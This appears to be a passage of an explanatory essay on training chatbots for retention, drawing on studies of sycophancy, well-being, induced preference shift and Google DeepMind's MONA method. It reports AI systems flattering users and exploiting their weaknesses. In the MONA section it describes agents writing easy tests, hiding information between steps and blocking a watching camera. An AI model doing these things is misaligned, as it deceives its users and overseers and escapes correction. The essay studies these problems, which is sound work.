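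In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want to return to a chatbot that makes their conflicts worse. They first measured how often 11 language models available in 2025 approved of what users had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

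They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight exchanges. The instructions to the chatbot appear in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

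| Outcome | Flattering version minus critical version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the chatbot's replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Willingness to repair the relationship differed by 1.0 to 1.3 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI system had, but it influenced both groups about equally.

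If people do what they said they would, a company that trains on retention will reward flattery, much as it would by training on thumbs-ups. But the researchers asked about intentions right after a single conversation, so they don't know who returned to the chatbot or who apologized in real life. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from the harshness of the critical version.

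In the live experiment, nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the critical version had instructions to disapprove of everyone. A person who became more willing to apologize after talking to it had therefore not necessarily reached a better judgment. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence on this point because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

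### Advice that people follow without feeling better

A company could instead measure whether people act on a chatbot's advice. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed advice on personal problems more often than the control group followed advice on hobbies (75.6% against 59.5%). More than 60% followed the personal advice even when the stakes were high. Yet the personal advice had an effect, relative to the hobby chats, of −0.09 at first (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03) and −0.02 at the follow-up (−0.07 to 0.04) on a well-being score combining ten questionnaires.

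Giving the chatbot personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice given without it, but not above the hobby group's level. A company that trained on whether people followed advice could therefore make its chatbot more influential without making users better off.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show whether its advice was better or worse than no advice. Most participants discussed fairly minor problems, and only once. Averaging the results could have hidden harm, or a large benefit, to the few with serious problems. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, which an ordinary chatbot might have sent.

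### Heavy users and people who stop

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and their conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, socializing or dependence. But people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less.

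Measured by retention, these heavy users would be the product's greatest successes. The trial doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were on average less lonely at the end of the trial but socialized less. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers acknowledged that no group went without ChatGPT. The changes might therefore have had another cause, such as the time of year.

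The finding had little immediate effect on the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers at OpenAI suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues considered the trial too small and not rigorous enough, and nothing came of the suggestion for months. Emotional use also may not show up in a platform's averages because it is concentrated in a small group of heavy users, according to a summary by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

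Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided self-selection by paying regular users to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

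Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03), enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The frequency of in-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and people's sense of social support rose by 0.10. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Even a chatbot that people use only for chores may take away reasons to talk to others, which resembles the fall in W.

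But stopping did not significantly change people's emotional state, their broader well-being or the time they spent working. The effect on loneliness is also small, and several features of the study make it uncertain:

- About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because complying earned the first group $80 and the second $5.71. Correcting for this gave similar results, but a correction can use only what the researchers had recorded.
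- About a fifth of the two-week group who finished had broken the rules or said they had, which probably made the measured effect smaller.
- Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out the people who value it most.

The experiment also compares having AI assistants with not having them, so it doesn't show which replies or habits of a chatbot lead to loneliness. A company therefore couldn't use the result to reward one answer over another.

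Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant effect of a companion chatbot on social health or relationships. But with two equal groups of that total size, a simple comparison would need a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is four times the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured.

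### The case for retention

Retention still has advantages over a company's own idea of what is good for people. Users know things about their lives that no survey covers. The woman with the dog bowls might prefer six months of running a failing business to another ten years in her old job, and a company that looked only at her savings would count her choice as a mistake. If she keeps using the chatbot after the business closes, that is at least some evidence that she doesn't blame it.

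Retention is also harder to fake than a thumbs-up. A user can give one pleasing answer a thumbs-up for free, but she pays for a subscription every month, and by the time she renews it she has seen how some of the earlier advice turned out. To keep her subscribed through flattery alone, a chatbot would have to fool her for months. In Microsoft's Bing experiment, the number of searches hid the fact that results had got worse, but return visits eventually showed it. Retention data also cover every user, while a survey misses those who don't reply.

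These advantages depend on users being able to notice bad results and go elsewhere. A programmer whose code keeps breaking can switch to another tool, but someone who doesn't realize they have adopted a false belief has no reason to switch.

Retention can even be lower for a product that helps its users more. Suppose two chatbots help people look for work. With the first, 60% of users find a job within three months, and with the second, 40% do. With either chatbot, 30% of users who find a job keep using it, compared with 80% of those who don't. The first chatbot then retains 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50% of its users, and the second retains 60%. Training on retention would therefore favor the second.

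OpenAI has acknowledged part of this problem. Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) puts more emphasis on whether people leave "having done what you came for" than on time spent or clicks. It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announces reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

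OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will keep subscribing. That may well be true, but people who keep subscribing haven't necessarily been helped. The job-seekers who stayed with the second chatbot did so because they still had no job. OpenAI's statement describes what the company wants to achieve, but doesn't specify the rewards used in training or how much weight the company gives return visits when choosing between versions.

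### A mode trained for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that every provider offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. The ordinary model would remain for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where people can judge the result immediately. For personal matters, users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or act as a coach who challenges them.

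One example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer the first time. If the answer is repeated for weeks, it can keep the person from facing the situation, but a rater who sees one answer at a time has no reason to mark it down.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores a single reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it encourages the user to consider another person's view. The second uses a model's predictions of how a conversation will turn out to supply earlier rewards through potential-based shaping. Someone still has to decide what a good outcome is, because shaping doesn't define the goal. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such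 as how much people regret them.

Follow-up surveys could at least help evaluate such a mode. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being between two versions takes about 6,300 replies per version, which a large company could collect. The company would need to offer the mode to a random group of users and compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, because people who choose a coach may already be more determined to change.

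The most serious objection is paternalism. People disagree about what a good life is, and a company that trains for well-being has to choose a definition. Its chatbot could then push that definition on users and present this as coaching. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, and could leave it or overrule the assistant at any time. When the assistant disagreed with users, it would give a short reason based on their own stated goals and the evidence. Anderson and colleagues concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels also influence people, and they want independent audits of both.

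The reply is convincing for someone who knows she wants to be challenged. It helps less when a person's wishes conflict, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. She might choose the coach on reflection in the morning, then switch it off on impulse at midnight, when it would be most useful. Delaying the switch-off would help, but it would also take away some of the control that makes the proposal acceptable. The people most open to flattery may also be the least likely to choose a mode without it.

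Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way improves people's lives. Anderson and colleagues cite the trial by Luettgau and colleagues as a sign that current assistants don't serve people well, but that trial didn't compare models trained for different goals. Anderson and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with good therapists, coaches and mentors, who earn trust by saying things people don't want to hear.

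### Rewarding a system for changing its users

Another weakness of retention, surveys and later ratings is that they record what the user wants at the time of measurement, when the system may already have changed it. Researchers call this change induced preference shift.

Suppose a news app can show a reader either a varied mix of stories, which earns a reward of 0.5 a day, or angry political clips. She doesn't much like the clips at first, so they earn only 0.3 a day for the first 30 days. After that she has come to share their outlook and wants more of them, so they earn 0.8 a day.

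| Days counted | Total reward for varied news | Total reward for angry clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 180 | 90 | 129 |

A system that counts only today's reward chooses the varied news. The clips bring less reward in the first month but make the user more enthusiastic, so a system that counts more than 50 days ahead chooses them. By her original tastes, the clips were worth only 54 over the 180 days. But if the company surveys her at the end, she will say she likes them. Hindsight feedback wouldn't reveal the problem either, because she would give it after her tastes had changed.

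This differs from the manipulation in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had. A short horizon was enough for that, whereas the longer horizon here makes it worthwhile to turn the user into someone easier to please.

A short horizon gives only partial protection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that if an outer process kept selecting the systems with the best results over time, even systems trained to consider only the immediate reward could learn to change the data they later learn from. These changes can include the kinds of users they serve. A company does something similar when it trains several versions on daily clicks and releases the one with the highest retention after three months. If one version happens to show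 more angry clips and has the highest retention as a result, the company will select it even though it never rewarded long-term planning in training.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change users' preferences before deployment. They compare the prediction with how preferences would develop under a recommender that people consider safe, and penalize large departures. In simulations, systems trained for long-term engagement shifted users' preferences, and the penalty reduced the shift.

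It is hard to choose the right comparison. People's tastes change anyway, and they often welcome the change, as when someone comes to enjoy opera. A strict penalty on such changes would discourage a recommender from introducing that person to opera. The method also needs an accurate model of how preferences change, but a company can observe only what people click on and say.

### Foresight from an overseer

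Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, take a different approach. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system learns from each step's own reward and receives no credit for anything that happens later. To keep it from being short-sighted, an overseer judges each step by how much it seems to improve future prospects, and this judgment becomes part of the reward:

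reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

In the news example, an overseer might give the angry clips an approval of −0.1 because they seem likely to narrow the reader's interests. Their total is then 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the varied news, and the gain of 129 over six months is not used in training. The system can still give up immediate reward for a later benefit if the overseer recognizes that benefit. A demanding documentary with an immediate reward of 0.3 and an approval of 0.4 would score 0.7, more than the varied news.

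Farquhar and colleagues describe the overseer's approval in MONA as a kind of reward shaping. Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA is meant to change which behaviour is best. It gives up multi-step plans that earn a high reward if the overseer doesn't understand why they earn it.

They tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing and passing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the tests earned approval for their quality and no credit for the later pass, so making them easy brought no benefit.
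- **Loan applications.** A model processed an application in one step and made a decision in the next. Ordinary training could reward it for hiding information in the first step that the second was not supposed to use. MONA removed that reward because the first step gained nothing from the decision.
- **Boxes and a camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. The agent trained with MONA did the intended task.

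In these tests, the overseer didn't have to recognize the trick to prevent it, because a preparatory step, such as moving a box in front of the camera, earned no reward from its later payoff.

A system trained with MONA also misses good plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Suppose a step lowers today's reward by 0.2 and brings a real benefit of 1 next month, but the overseer expects a benefit of only 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover from experience that the step is worthwhile, while MONA would teach the system to avoid it. The loss could be large in areas where the best strategies surprise experts. A company can recover some of the performance by using longer stretches of ordinary optimization, but each extension leaves more room for tricks that take several steps.

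MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues present it as a way to exchange multi-step reward hacking for the single-step kind, which they consider easier to deal with. But single-step hacking is already a serious problem for a chatbot that learns from its users. If the user's thumbs-up served as the approval, praise for the dog-bowl business would earn a high reward immediately, just as it does without MONA. The overseer has to be someone the reply doesn't flatter, such as a business adviser who reads the conversation and estimates how the plan will turn out.

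The company also cannot simply replace the adviser with a prediction of retention. A predictor trained on past users would learn that people who watch angry clips become more active, and it would add that later activity to the reward for showing the clips. The system would then be optimizing over months again, even though each update covered only one step. Human advisers could judge for themselves where a conversation was leading, but they are too expensive to use for more than a small share of conversations. A reward model trained on their judgments could cover the rest, with the usual risk of over-optimization.
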